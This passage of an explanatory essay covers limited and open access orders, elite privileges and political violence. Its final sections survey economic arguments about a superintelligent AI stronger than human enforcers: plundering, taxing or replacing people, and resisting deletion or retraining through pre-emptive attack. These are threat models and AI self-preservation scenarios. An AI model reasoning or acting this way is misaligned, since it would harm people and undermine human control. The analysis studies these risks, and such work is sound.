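Here t is the tax rate, and q measures how much better the coalition cooperates in a fight. The exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting, as in the earlier contest formula. Suppose m is one half and q is 2, so a coalition controls twice as much production as an equal number of warlords. The coalition's best tax rate depends on how strongly output responds to the producers' effort.

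| Extra output from 10% more effort | Tax rate | Coalition members per warlord | Production the coalition controls | Output the producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 2.25 | 75% | 19% |
| 5% | 50% | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 7.5% | 25% | 0.25 | 50% | 38% |

Where output responds strongly to effort, the coalition cuts its tax rate. But lower taxes make membership less profitable, so more leaders become warlords, and they take much of what the producers would have gained. Better cooperation within the coalition is more effective. If q rises to 4 in the last row, there is one coalition member for each warlord, the coalition controls 80 per cent of production, and the producers keep 60 per cent of their output.

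Something like this happened in Liberia in the 1980s, when officers left the army with their soldiers and began to live by plunder. But the model probably exaggerates the harm warlords do, because it assumes they never expect to stay. The FDLR, for example, taxed its villages in eastern Congo for years before it began to raid them.

### The violence trap

War does more damage in a country whose people depend on one another's work. If a car factory buys parts from ten provinces, fighting in any of them can stop production. The factory is also worth less to a conqueror than a gold mine, because its engineers may leave and its foreign customers can buy elsewhere.

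Suppose such a factory economy raises our leader's cost of fighting from 15 to 35. He then expects only 5 from a war, so he stays peaceful even after he loses his salt monopoly. If the prize also falls from 100 to 60, he expects to lose 11 by fighting and needs no rent to stay peaceful. A complex economy can therefore open its markets without the danger that a simple one would face.

People build complex economies only if they are free to start businesses and confident that nobody will seize them. A limited access order restricts that freedom and cannot guarantee that security. Cox, North and Weingast (2019) argue in *The Violence Trap* that this keeps poor countries poor. Leaders restrict entry to keep the peace, so the economy stays simple and people have little to lose by fighting. After each war, whoever restores order faces the same simple economy and again has to grant privileges to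 keep the peace.

Their evidence includes how long 697 regimes in 162 countries have lasted since 1840.

| Countries by income per head | Median length of a regime | Longest-lasting tenth of regimes |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 8 years | 50 years or more |
| Poorer half | 7 years | 34 years or more |
| Between the richest 10% and the richest 25% | 12.5 years | 71 years or more |
| Richest 10% | 60 years | 131 years or more |

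The differences are large, but counting each regime equally makes the world look less stable than it is. If one country had a single regime for a century and another had 20 regimes of five years each, the median regime would have lasted five years, although at any moment one of the two countries had a regime that lasted a century. The figures also cannot show whether wealth prevents violence or peace creates wealth, and the theory predicts both.

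North and colleagues compared countries' growth between 1950 and 2004. Countries with incomes below 2,000 dollars a head in 2000 grew in only 56 per cent of years, by an average of 5.4 per cent, and shrank by about as much in the other years. Rich countries without large oil revenues grew in 84 per cent of years. They grew more slowly in good years, by 3.9 per cent, but shrank by only 2.3 per cent in bad ones. Their growth averaged roughly 2.9 per cent a year, against 0.6 per cent for the poorest countries. Poor countries therefore seem to be held back more by how often they shrink than by an inability to grow. However, part of the gap comes from grouping countries by their income near the end of the period, because a country that had kept shrinking was unlikely to be rich by then.

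Weingast (2017), in *Adam Smith's Theory of Violence and the Political Economics of Development*, uses *The Wealth of Nations* to explain how some places escaped the trap. Smith thought that the threat of plunder kept feudal Europe poor. Kings, who wanted allies against the great lords, then gave towns the right to govern and defend themselves in return for taxes and soldiers. A town needed both trade and walls, because trade alone would have attracted the lords and a poor town could not have paid for walls.

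Smith gives ordinary townspeople a larger role than do North and colleagues, who hold that organisations in limited access orders normally come from the elite and depend on the state. Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) disagree with this view in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*. From the 11th century, merchants, craftsmen and farmers in western Europe founded thousands of guilds and self-governing towns and villages, many of which settled their own disputes. In 1302 militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated a French army with 2,500 knights at the Battle of the Golden Spurs.

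In their version of the model, such organisations protect part of the producers' output from armed men. At first the armed men gain too, because producers work harder and there is more to tax, but they lose once too much output is protected. This may explain why lords tolerated towns for so long. Van Bavel and colleagues add that medieval growth was strongest in Italy and the Low Countries, where towns were most independent. Trade could have made these places both rich and independent, so the pattern does not prove that the organisations caused the growth. Some towns also came to exploit producers themselves, as Florence did in the countryside around it.

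### Objections to the theory

The political scientist Robert Bates criticized North and colleagues in a 2010 review for not specifying what the people in their theory want or what choices they face. North and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism, calling their theory a conceptual framework and saying that their historical examples illustrated it but did not test it. The formal models answer part of Bates's criticism, but only by leaving things out. Van Besouw and colleagues, for example, treat all armed leaders as equally strong, so their model cannot show what happens when one leader's power grows.

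The reasoning can also become circular, because one can say that privileges matched power whenever a country is at peace and that they did not whenever a war breaks out. Testing the theory requires measuring power before the outcome is known. The economists Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi came close to this in a 2015 study of cabinets in 15 African countries. They found that ethnic groups held ministries roughly in proportion to their share of the population, an imperfect but independent measure of how many fighters a group could raise. This is good evidence that rulers share offices according to strength, but weaker evidence that sharing them prevents wars.

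Gray (2015), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, objects that the categories are too broad, since they put Tanzania in the 1970s together with Nazi Germany. She also argues that the theory ignores the struggles of ordinary people and treats them mainly as followers for leaders to mobilise. In the salt example, the customers pay for the peace but have no say in it. The formula could include customers as another party with some chance of winning a revolt. Leaders would then have to lower the price of salt when that chance rose. North and colleagues do not develop this possibility, and their account of how violence shapes societies largely leaves out revolutions such as France's.

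Peace among leaders may also coexist with great violence against everyone else, as in North Korea. Gray warns that foreign donors could use the theory to justify supporting repressive governments in the name of stability. The theory does not require such support, since a leader may need much less than he takes, but it gives donors no way to work out how much he needs.

The economist Mushtaq Khan, who wrote the chapter on Bangladesh in *In the Shadow of Violence*, agrees that privileges have to fit the distribution of power. But according to Gray, he attributes that distribution to the kind of economy a country has. Where few firms make large profits, the government collects too little tax to enforce its laws, and powerful people protect their incomes through personal followers. In rich countries, the owners of profitable firms have the money and the motive to support laws that protect property.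 Khan therefore puts more weight on whether firms learn to compete.

Some rents help their recipients learn. In the 1970s, rich countries limited clothing imports from South Korea but not from Bangladesh, which gave producers in Bangladesh an advantage. The Korean company Daewoo formed a partnership with a Bangladeshi firm, Desh, and in 1979 trained about 130 Desh employees in Korea. Most of them later left to work for other clothing firms or start their own. Like someone with a salt monopoly, Desh's owner had good political connections, but he could profit from the advantage only by making clothes that foreigners would buy.

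## How elite privileges become general rights

Few people run a large firm in a limited access order without political connections like those of Desh's owner. North and colleagues argue that today's open access orders removed this requirement in two steps. First, members of the elite began to deal with one another under rules that applied regardless of who they were. Governments then extended the same rules to everyone else.

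No one in the 18th century could have planned this change, because no open access society had ever existed. North and colleagues therefore look for changes that benefited powerful people at the time. They identify three "doorstep conditions" for the second step: rule of law for elites, organisations that outlive their members, and political control of all armed forces.

### Rule of law for elites

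Early laws often treated people differently depending on who they were. Among the Franks, the penalty for killing a lord was much heavier than the penalty for killing a slave. Under rule of law for elites, courts apply the same rules to everyone of a given rank and do not favour the stronger side, but the law may still treat ordinary people far worse.

English land law took more than five centuries to reach this point. In 1100 Henry I promised that his tenants' heirs could inherit their land after paying a fair fee. Elites held land under several legal forms until an act of 1660 left essentially one. Until then, a powerful lord was more likely to win a lawsuit over land, and in the 15th century lords also fought over land with armed followers.

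Suppose a field would yield 10 a year to a skilled landowner but only 6 to a powerful lord who farms it badly. If the lord has an even chance of taking the field through the courts, it is worth only 5 a year to the skilled landowner, so he cannot outbid the lord. With impartial courts it is worth 10 to him, so he can buy it from the lord for the equivalent of 8 a year and both gain.

Shared rights are also easier to defend. When a king stops one lord's heir from inheriting, the other lords lose nothing if the right came from that lord's personal charter. But if they all hold the same right, the case sets a precedent that puts their own land at risk. A lord with land worth 100 who now faces an extra 5 per cent risk of losing it is 5 worse off on average, so he has reason to spend 2 on helping his neighbour.

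This condition fails when courts cannot enforce rights even for the rich. According to North and colleagues, banks in Mexico owned by powerful people could not get courts to enforce property rights clearly enough to support mortgage lending.

### Organisations that outlive their members

A partnership ends when a partner dies or leaves, but a corporation continues, because the law treats it as a person separate from its members. Elites gain from this because corporations can lend, borrow and invest for longer than one lifetime.

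A corporation is only as durable as the state that recognises it. If a corporation's charter lapses when the king dies, and he has a one-in-fifteen chance of dying each year, the charter has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Roman law recognised corporations, but an emperor could dissolve any of them.

Medieval lawyers distinguished the king's mortal body from his office, which never died. The crown's property belonged to the office, and the king could give it away only with the consent of a body such as Parliament, which also outlived its members. North and colleagues conclude that a state cannot create one lasting organisation on its own, because each needs others to hold it to its promises. The medieval church shows how such checks can fail. The Council of Constance, which met from 1414, tried to restrain popes by requiring regular councils, but popes had stopped calling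 them by mid-century.

Even the early United States had not fully separated offices from the people who held them. In almost every state, the treasurer legally owned the accounts and the money in them. When he died or left office, the state had to audit his accounts and sometimes spent years in court.

### Political control of the army

The third condition requires a single organisation to control all the country's military forces, and civilians to control that organisation. North and colleagues consider this the hardest to achieve. As long as several lords have armies, each can punish the others. If a single army has all the weapons, nobody can punish it by force, so the lords will disarm only if they trust some other way of restraining it.

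Control over money is one such restraint. Commanders decide how to fight, while a separate body decides whether to fight and how much to spend. But soldiers can seize money, so this works only if the body that pays them is strong and independent. The other two conditions help create such bodies, although North and colleagues do not insist on a fixed order.

Political control of a single army does not by itself secure general rights. The Soviet Union had such control, but it had no courts or private organisations that could restrain the party. Elections alone do not put an army under political control if it still chooses its own leaders, freely buys and sells its own businesses or places serving officers in the legislature. Myanmar's army did much of this. The 2008 constitution gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, and it owned large conglomerates. It allowed a civilian government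 to take office, but seized power in February 2021 after its opponents won another election.

The British navy shows how lenders and suppliers can restrain a military force. In the 1660s Denis Gauden fed the navy largely on his own credit, and in 1665 it owed him almost £426,000. Newcomers could not easily compete with him because they did not know whether the navy would pay them first or last.

In the 18th century, the navy paid with bills that it promised to redeem in the order it issued them. A supplier who had delivered beef worth £1,000 could sell his bill immediately for, say, £950, so he no longer needed a friend in the navy office. Several large firms could now compete, and food became better and cheaper. If the navy paid late, buyers would offer less for its next bills, and its supplies would cost more.

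Around 1700 a large fleet could stay at sea for only about a month before poor food weakened its crews. In 1759 Admiral Edward Hawke kept his fleet off the French coast for six months and then defeated the French at Quiberon Bay. North and colleagues say they do not know who the fleet's suppliers were or whether they were corporations, so the case is stronger evidence for the value of bills that anyone could buy than for the role of lasting private organisations.

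### Opening parties and companies to everyone

By about 1800 Britain, France and the United States had reached the doorstep, in North and colleagues' account, but their leaders still distrusted organised parties and companies. George Washington warned in 1796 that parties could help unscrupulous men seize power. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 had stopped businesses from acting as corporations without official permission, and France's constitution of 1791 abolished trade and craft corporations. These fears were reasonable while governments granted charters one at a time, because a faction could use the charters to win supporters.

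In the 1820s, a New York group led by Martin Van Buren, who later became president, changed the state constitution so that a new bank needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature. Only his group could get that majority. It gave charters to its friends, who paid for its election campaigns.

Many states also borrowed heavily to build canals and support banks, often promising voters that they would not have to pay. After the economy turned down in 1839, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. Between 1842 and 1851 twelve states wrote new constitutions. Eight of these required general incorporation, under which anyone who met the published rules could form a corporation, so politicians could no longer sell incorporation as a privilege.

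In Britain, businessmen who could not get charters pressed for change. Around 720 companies had shares trading in London in 1843. An act of 1844 let founders register a company without Parliament's approval, and 1,639 had provisionally registered within 14 months, although some never did any business. In France, the government approved about 14 corporations a year between 1842 and 1866, and French firms began registering in Britain, where it was easier. After France allowed free registration in 1867, the average rose to 219 corporations a year.

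Parties opened up partly by accident. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to growing industrial towns and the vote to more property owners. It also required voters to register, so the Conservative leader Robert Peel organised local societies to register his supporters, and his opponents had to copy him.

French politics stayed dangerous for longer. After Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in 1851, his government arrested about 27,000 people. In 1877 the conservative president, Patrice de MacMahon, lost an election and accepted the result. The victorious republicans let their opponents keep their newspapers and organisations, and in 1884 they legalised trade unions.

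| | Companies could form without special approval | Mass parties | Votes for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1844, with limited liability from the mid-1850s | From the 1830s | Extended in stages from 1832 |
| France | 1867 | Between the 1870s and 1900s, depending on the historian | Nearly all men from 1848, with interruptions |
| United States | In many states by the 1850s | From the 1820s and 1830s | Most white men by the 1840s |

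Extending the vote to everyone else took much longer. Women won the vote on equal terms with men in 1920 in the United States, 1928 in Britain and 1944 in France. Most Black people in the American South could not vote in practice until 1965.

### Why competition now supports peace

An open access order separates the control of force from most other kinds of power. The state controls the army and police, and uses them under rules that do not depend on who is in office. Parties compete to run the state but cannot keep their own armies. Firms, churches, unions and clubs mostly pursue other aims, but can pay for lawyers, newspapers or opposition candidates if a government threatens them. Weingast's merchants and landowners could restrain a ruler only if each group expected the other to resist. People who already belong to organisations can find allies more quickly.

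In the earlier example, opening the salt trade endangered peace because the man who lost his monopoly had fighters. Where the state controls all armed force, he would have none, so he might lose money, but nobody would need to bribe him to keep the peace. Economic change is also safer because it no longer upsets a balance among armed leaders. For example, an email company can put a fax machine maker out of business without risking a civil war.

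Political competition is safer for a similar reason. Suppose an election winner can shut down the losers' party and seize their businesses. A losing leader who keeps the peace is left with nothing. If he faces the same odds and costs as the leader with the salt monopoly, a 0.4 chance of winning 100 at a cost of 15, he expects to gain 25 by fighting, so he fights.

Now suppose the courts protect his business, worth 50, and holding office is worth only 30 because the constitution limits what the winner can take. He has a 0.4 chance of winning the next election, so keeping the peace is worth 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62. Fighting would put his business at risk, so even if he still had a 0.4 chance of winning by force, it would be worth only 0.4 × 80 − 15 = 17.

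*Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* (Wallis 2008) contrasts two disputed elections. Many American Democrats put the rules above their party when they accepted the Supreme Court's ruling that George W. Bush had won in 2000. In Kenya in 2008, leaders changed the rules to suit their organisations, ending post-election violence by amending the constitution to create the office of prime minister.

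Open access is compatible with large government. According to North and colleagues, government spending averaged 53 per cent of national income in countries with incomes above 20,000 dollars a head, compared with 27 per cent in those between 2,000 and 5,000. Schools, pensions and unemployment insurance make losing a job less ruinous, so people have less reason to turn against competition.

### Did elites open the door willingly?

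In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when they fear revolution. Elites may break a promise to help the poor once the crisis passes, but the vote gives the poor lasting power to enforce it. North and colleagues reply that elites are too divided to decide as a group to share power, and that the first reforms mainly settled disputes among elites.

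Britain's 1832 Reform Act supports both arguments. It kept property requirements for voting and gave rioters little, but fear of unrest probably helped to pass it. Riots broke out in several towns after the House of Lords rejected an earlier version in 1831. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places more exposed to the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers.

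In *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* (2014), the economic historians Sheilagh Ogilvie and A. W. Carus argue, against the usual account, that property in England was fairly secure centuries before 1688, and that neither secure property nor economic growth began suddenly after that year's revolution. Medieval villagers regularly bought and sold land. This evidence weakens the idea that secure rights began with the elite and spread downwards.

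Ogilvie and Carus also distinguish rules that apply to everyone from rules that protect a particular group. Secure rights for a guild or a serf-owner can hold back growth for generations. The parliament of Württemberg, in south-west Germany, supported monopolies that benefited its members' families and friends. Elites may therefore secure their privileges without ever extending them to others. North and colleagues accept that the doorstep conditions do not guarantee a transition, and think Athens, republican Rome and some Italian city-states reached the doorstep but went no further.

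### Few cases, chosen afterwards

North and colleagues derived the conditions by studying countries that had already succeeded. Most of the roughly 25 open access countries are in Western Europe or were settled from it, so they provide far fewer than 25 independent tests. In the theory, as Gray explains, transition also requires enough independent organisations with an interest in impersonal rules, but the theory sets no threshold for how many are enough.

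Cross-country statistics broadly support a link between the three doorstep conditions and later political and economic outcomes, but the strength of the link varies. It is also hard to separate the effect of the conditions from that of wealth, which pays for better courts. *Carolingians at the Doorstep* (Young 2020) applies the theory to early medieval Europe, which it treats as a maturing limited access order. It is worthwhile to test the theory on cases its creators did not use to build it. But Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire in 843, so we can learn more from this case about how societies approach the doorstep than about how they cross it.

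North and colleagues also expect economic and political access to open together. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2017), in *Introduction to "Organizations, Civil Society, and the Roots of Development"*, find a looser connection. By the 1870s, most companies in France and Germany no longer needed special approval, but other kinds of organisation still needed state permission. Some democratic governments repressed associations, and general incorporation came before industrialisation in some places and after it in others. This qualification is significant because Wallis helped to create the original theory.

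### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) gives ordinary people a larger role. They argue that liberty needs a strong state and a society strong enough to control it. If the state is much stronger, the result is despotism. If society is much stronger, no state can enforce rules, and custom or feud may govern people's lives. In the "corridor" between these conditions, each side has to grow stronger to keep up with the other.

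Suppose that a country is in the corridor when neither side is more than twice as strong as the other, and that a war adds 3 to each state's strength.

| | State and society before the war | State and society after the war | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 6 and 4 | 9 and 4 | Leaves the corridor |
| Switzerland | 2 and 6 | 5 and 6 | Enters the corridor |
| Montenegro | 0 and 8 | 3 and 8 | Stays outside, with a weak state |

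The numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Robinson use these three places to explain why war had such different effects on European states. In their 2023 formal model, the state and society both keep investing in their power when they are closely matched, but a side that falls far behind stops investing. Papazyan's model of rival factions has a similar result.

The corridor theory explains better than the doorstep conditions why the same shock can help one country and harm another. But it is just as hard to test in advance, because there is no agreed measure of a society's strength. The two theories are partly compatible, since the independent organisations that North and colleagues emphasise are one source of that strength.

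### Faster transitions and reversals

*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) acknowledges that few countries have made the transition since the Second World War. South Korea did so quickly. A general took power in 1961, and his government gave favoured business groups cheap loans. After mass protests in 1987 the country held a direct presidential election, and in 1993 President Kim Young-sam began removing a secret faction of officers from the army's top posts. In Taiwan, the ruling party ended martial law in 1987 and gave up the presidency after losing the election of 2000.

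North and colleagues can explain the speed, because later countries could copy institutions that England had taken centuries to develop. Their account fits the causes less well. In his chapter on South Korea for *In the Shadow of Violence*, Jong-sung You stresses the land reform of around 1950, which broke the power of the landlords and helped open up education. The reform came under pressure from communist North Korea, which had already given land to its peasants. Students and workers then led many of the protests that forced the generals to accept elections. The threat from below in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory seems to have mattered at least as much as bargains among the elite.

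Countries can also move back from general rights to elite privileges. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and rewrote the constitution and the election law. Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, became the country's richest person with the help of public contracts. Elections continued, but the government was again using economic favours to reward its supporters. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government seized more than 900 companies and closed over a thousand associations and foundations, which showed that organisations that had seemed permanent still needed the government's permission to exist.

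The peaceful transfer of power has been tested in richer democracies too. In January 2021 supporters of the defeated American president, Donald Trump, stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his successor. Courts had already rejected his side's lawsuits, officials from his own party had refused to change the results, and Congress finished the count that night. The violence failed, but people could no longer take for granted the peaceful acceptance of defeat that Wallis had seen in 2000.

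In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Within three hours, 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers, many of whom had been slow to carry out their orders, withdrew. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

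## When one AI is stronger than every human enforcer

Yoon failed because he needed other people to cooperate. The restraints described so far all depend on a weakness like this. In Hobbes's argument the weakest person can kill the strongest, Myerson's ruler cannot fight without his captains, and a king's lords could have beaten him by joining forces. Others could hurt, replace or outnumber each of these powerful people. Humans might be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

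Governments can still overrule the companies that build AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials can also fine a company, arrest its managers or cut off the electricity to its data centres. These powers would be of little use against an AI that could evade or undo all of them.

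### From punishment to credit

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the economics of predatory rulers to an AI stronger than every human enforcer, and assumes away humanity's protections one at a time. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the humans who own it.

At first humans can still punish theft. The AI gains most by stealing unpunished, less by trading, and least by stealing and being punished. Suppose humans lose 6 if they let a theft pass, but only 2 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish, so the AI trades. If they would lose 8 by punishing, they will let the theft pass, so the AI steals.

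Thompson then assumes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control other territories and people can move some of their production there. Suppose that taking everything brings the local AI 10 this year and 2 in each later year, because producers leave. It can instead "skim", taking 6 every year and leaving people enough to make them stay. Firms in the furniture game faced the same choice between a large gain now and a smaller one every year. The AI skims if w, the weight it gives next year compared with this one, is at least (10−6)/(10−2), or one half.

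Moving helps only if the rival AI takes less, which Thompson assumes. The rival might need less zinc, for example. Moving also cannot prevent the first theft, because an impatient AI takes everything before anyone leaves.

If one AI dominates all the others, people have nowhere else to go. Like Olson's stationary bandit, the AI still has a reason to limit what it takes, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. With the same numbers, it taxes them at 6 a year if w is at least one half. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because software can have backups and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer could backfire. But an AI with backups may still expect its makers or a rival to replace it next year, and would then have the same reason to plunder as an insecure dictator.

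Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect later harvests. Humans can respond as the African villagers did, by keeping empty stores and trading on credit. If zinc is worth 5 to the AI after paying for it, and looking elsewhere is worth 3, the AI pays in advance as long as it values a payoff on the delivery date at least 0.6 times as much as the same payoff today. Otherwise it leaves the humans alone but poor, because they have too little to be worth robbing.

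Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might still enslave humanity, but argues that it would then provide food, health care and education as far as these raised output.

### When the land is worth more without the people

In all these cases, the AI gains from humans only through what they produce. Thompson's model leaves out the option of using their land, energy and materials for something else. If we add that option, an AI that taxes people has a selfish reason to spare them only while the tax exceeds what it could earn from the same resources without them.

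Suppose that machines on the same land would earn the AI 9 a year, instead of the 6 it collects in tax, and that removing the people and installing the machines has a one-time cost of 10. Before removing the people, the AI would take everything they had, which would cover that cost. The table gives the total value of each policy to the AI, with later years discounted.

| Weight given to next year | Take everything, leave people there | Tax every year | Replace the people |
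|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 81 |

An impatient AI plunders people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one clears them off the land to make room for machines. A Highland landlord who expected his grandchildren to inherit had the same reason to evict his tenants. The patience that protects people in Thompson's model endangers them once something else can use their resources better. If the machines would earn only 5 a year, replacing people would not be worthwhile, however patient the AI was.

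*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives nearly the same condition. It argues that "the human is better dead" when AI is cheap enough to replace a person at once and would use the person's resources well enough to cover the costs of theft and replacement. This could happen soon after AI overtakes human workers.

Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) works out when this would apply to AIs. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of computer chips. Suppose an AI could control a robot to look after its servers, using chip time worth 50 to its main goal. If a person will do the job in exchange for goods worth 20 to that goal, the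 AI does better by hiring the person.

This reasoning fails if the AI is short of something people also need. Growing a person's food and heating a home might take more energy than running the robot. An AI limited by energy would then, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would soon end such a shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

Even when an AI gains from hiring people, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. If a worker's food costs 20 and their work is worth 15 to the AI, no wage can both keep the worker alive and benefit the AI. A worker with savings could make up the difference, but only if the AI respected their right to those savings.

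### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which people can still hurt. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company will want to delete or retrain an AI that pursues goals the company does not share, and the AI can pursue those goals only if it prevents this. Since police and governments would support the company, the AI has reason to disable them too, and humans who foresee this have reason to attack first.

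They model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the furniture game's payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000. Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects deletion.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose humans get 5,000 from a one-sided attack on the AI, and the right guarantees the AI 1,500 of that if it obeys its owners. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a mutual attack, and humans prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no division works, because humans must give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which leaves them less than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the right later, since honoring it reduces their payoff every year.

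Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

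This sum treats later gains as worth the same as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, only increase the number of exchanges required, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. For trading to be worth as much as attacking, the figure has to be at least 99.94 per cent. That is easy to satisfy with thousands of exchanges a day, but not with a few small deals a year.

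Even with enough trade, humans and the AI are in an assurance game, so an AI that expects an attack should still attack first. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance that humans will stay peaceful is above one half. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance above about 6 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, while humans could still profit from exploiting them, so that the concession is convincing.

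Economic ties seem to reduce violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a government already protected those investors' shares.

An AI with property could also buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to arm itself or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and would withhold rights to privacy and reproduction. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since AIs would lose more from this than humans. These measures depend on humans remaining able to punish or hurt an AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

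### Would robbing humans endanger AIs' own property?

People who could not hurt an AI or do anything useful for it would need some other protection. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared them to retirees choosing a foreign country, who would care more about whether the inhabitants obey laws against theft than about what they value. Hanson thought that if robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, people could live comfortably off their property in a world they did not run.

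*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is hard to dispute, but Hanson's proposal matters most if nobody knows how to build such an AI. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson wrote that people had some reason to fear robots, but he thought that worrying about how far robots' values differ from ours distracts from better ways of keeping the peace.

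Hanson's comparison does not explain why AIs would keep applying the law to people who could not enforce it, but Assadi offers a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Property in Alaska, excluding federal holdings, is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights and enough soldiers to defeat them. Assadi argues that they hold back mainly because seizing the property would make everyone else wonder who was next and stop investing. If AIs own property too, seizing human property would likewise make every AI's property less secure.

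In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi cites Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of the fall.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AIs would want human labour. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, objected that AIs could seize the property of people who produce nothing without threatening anyone who still works. Assadi replied that each generation of AIs would expect newer ones to overtake it, so an AI with savings would not want it to become acceptable to take from those who produce nothing. After such a seizure, weaker AIs might refuse to work for the usual wages, which would hurt even the strongest AI.

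Suppose an AI owns 100 and would receive 10 as its share of the seized human property. It would then own 110, but others might later take everything it had. The AI would gain on average only if the seizure raised that risk by less than about 9 percentage points. If its share were 100, it would gain even if the added risk were almost 50 points. The protection Assadi describes is therefore strongest when people own a small part of the world's wealth. People are in the most danger if AIs become strong enough to rob them while humans still own nearly everything.

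### Property rights for AIs only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think the added risk would be close to zero. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that the farmer steals from people. AIs could consistently respect one another's property but not ours. If they could inspect one another's minds, they would not need to judge an AI's honesty by how it treated humans.

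They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the major decisions. They don't know when or how humans would take over, but they are confident that the mice would not stay in charge. They expect that laws leaving most of the Earth to humans would be just as unstable once humans could not defend their claim.

In response to comparisons with animals, Assadi argued that people cannot trade with ants or hens because those animals, unlike humans, cannot understand an offer. He noted that Amazon does not seize the stock of an ice cream seller on a beach, though its contracts and software are far beyond the seller. But the seller lives under a government stronger than Amazon. Filan added that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi thought the cases differed because animals do not respect a rule against such killing,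 and because until recently few people expected AIs that might treat humans as humans treat animals.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that people uphold the law partly because they expect others to punish anyone who breaks it, and that an obvious line between humans and AIs weakens this expectation. An attacker can then count on its own side's support. Robbing a clearly separate group may also look like a special case that sets no precedent.

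American history gives some support to this worry. By the 1820s many Cherokees had taken up settled farming, and their nation had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, yet in 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokees west. Assadi argues that the policy made other tribes distrust American promises and worsened later wars. But settlers went on buying land from one another with little fear that the government would remove them next. The precedent seems to have frightened other tribes much more than it frightened settlers. McGuire's internal colony, in which a majority taxes a recognisable minority at the highest rate that pays, depends on the same kind of division between groups.

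### What each argument assumes

| Argument | How AI power develops | What humans can offer | How AIs deal with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's taxing AI | One AI dominates | Output whose tax is worth more than their resources would yield without them | No other AI matters |
| Salib and Goldstein | AIs and humans can hurt each other for a long time | Useful work or resources | The model treats all AIs as one player |
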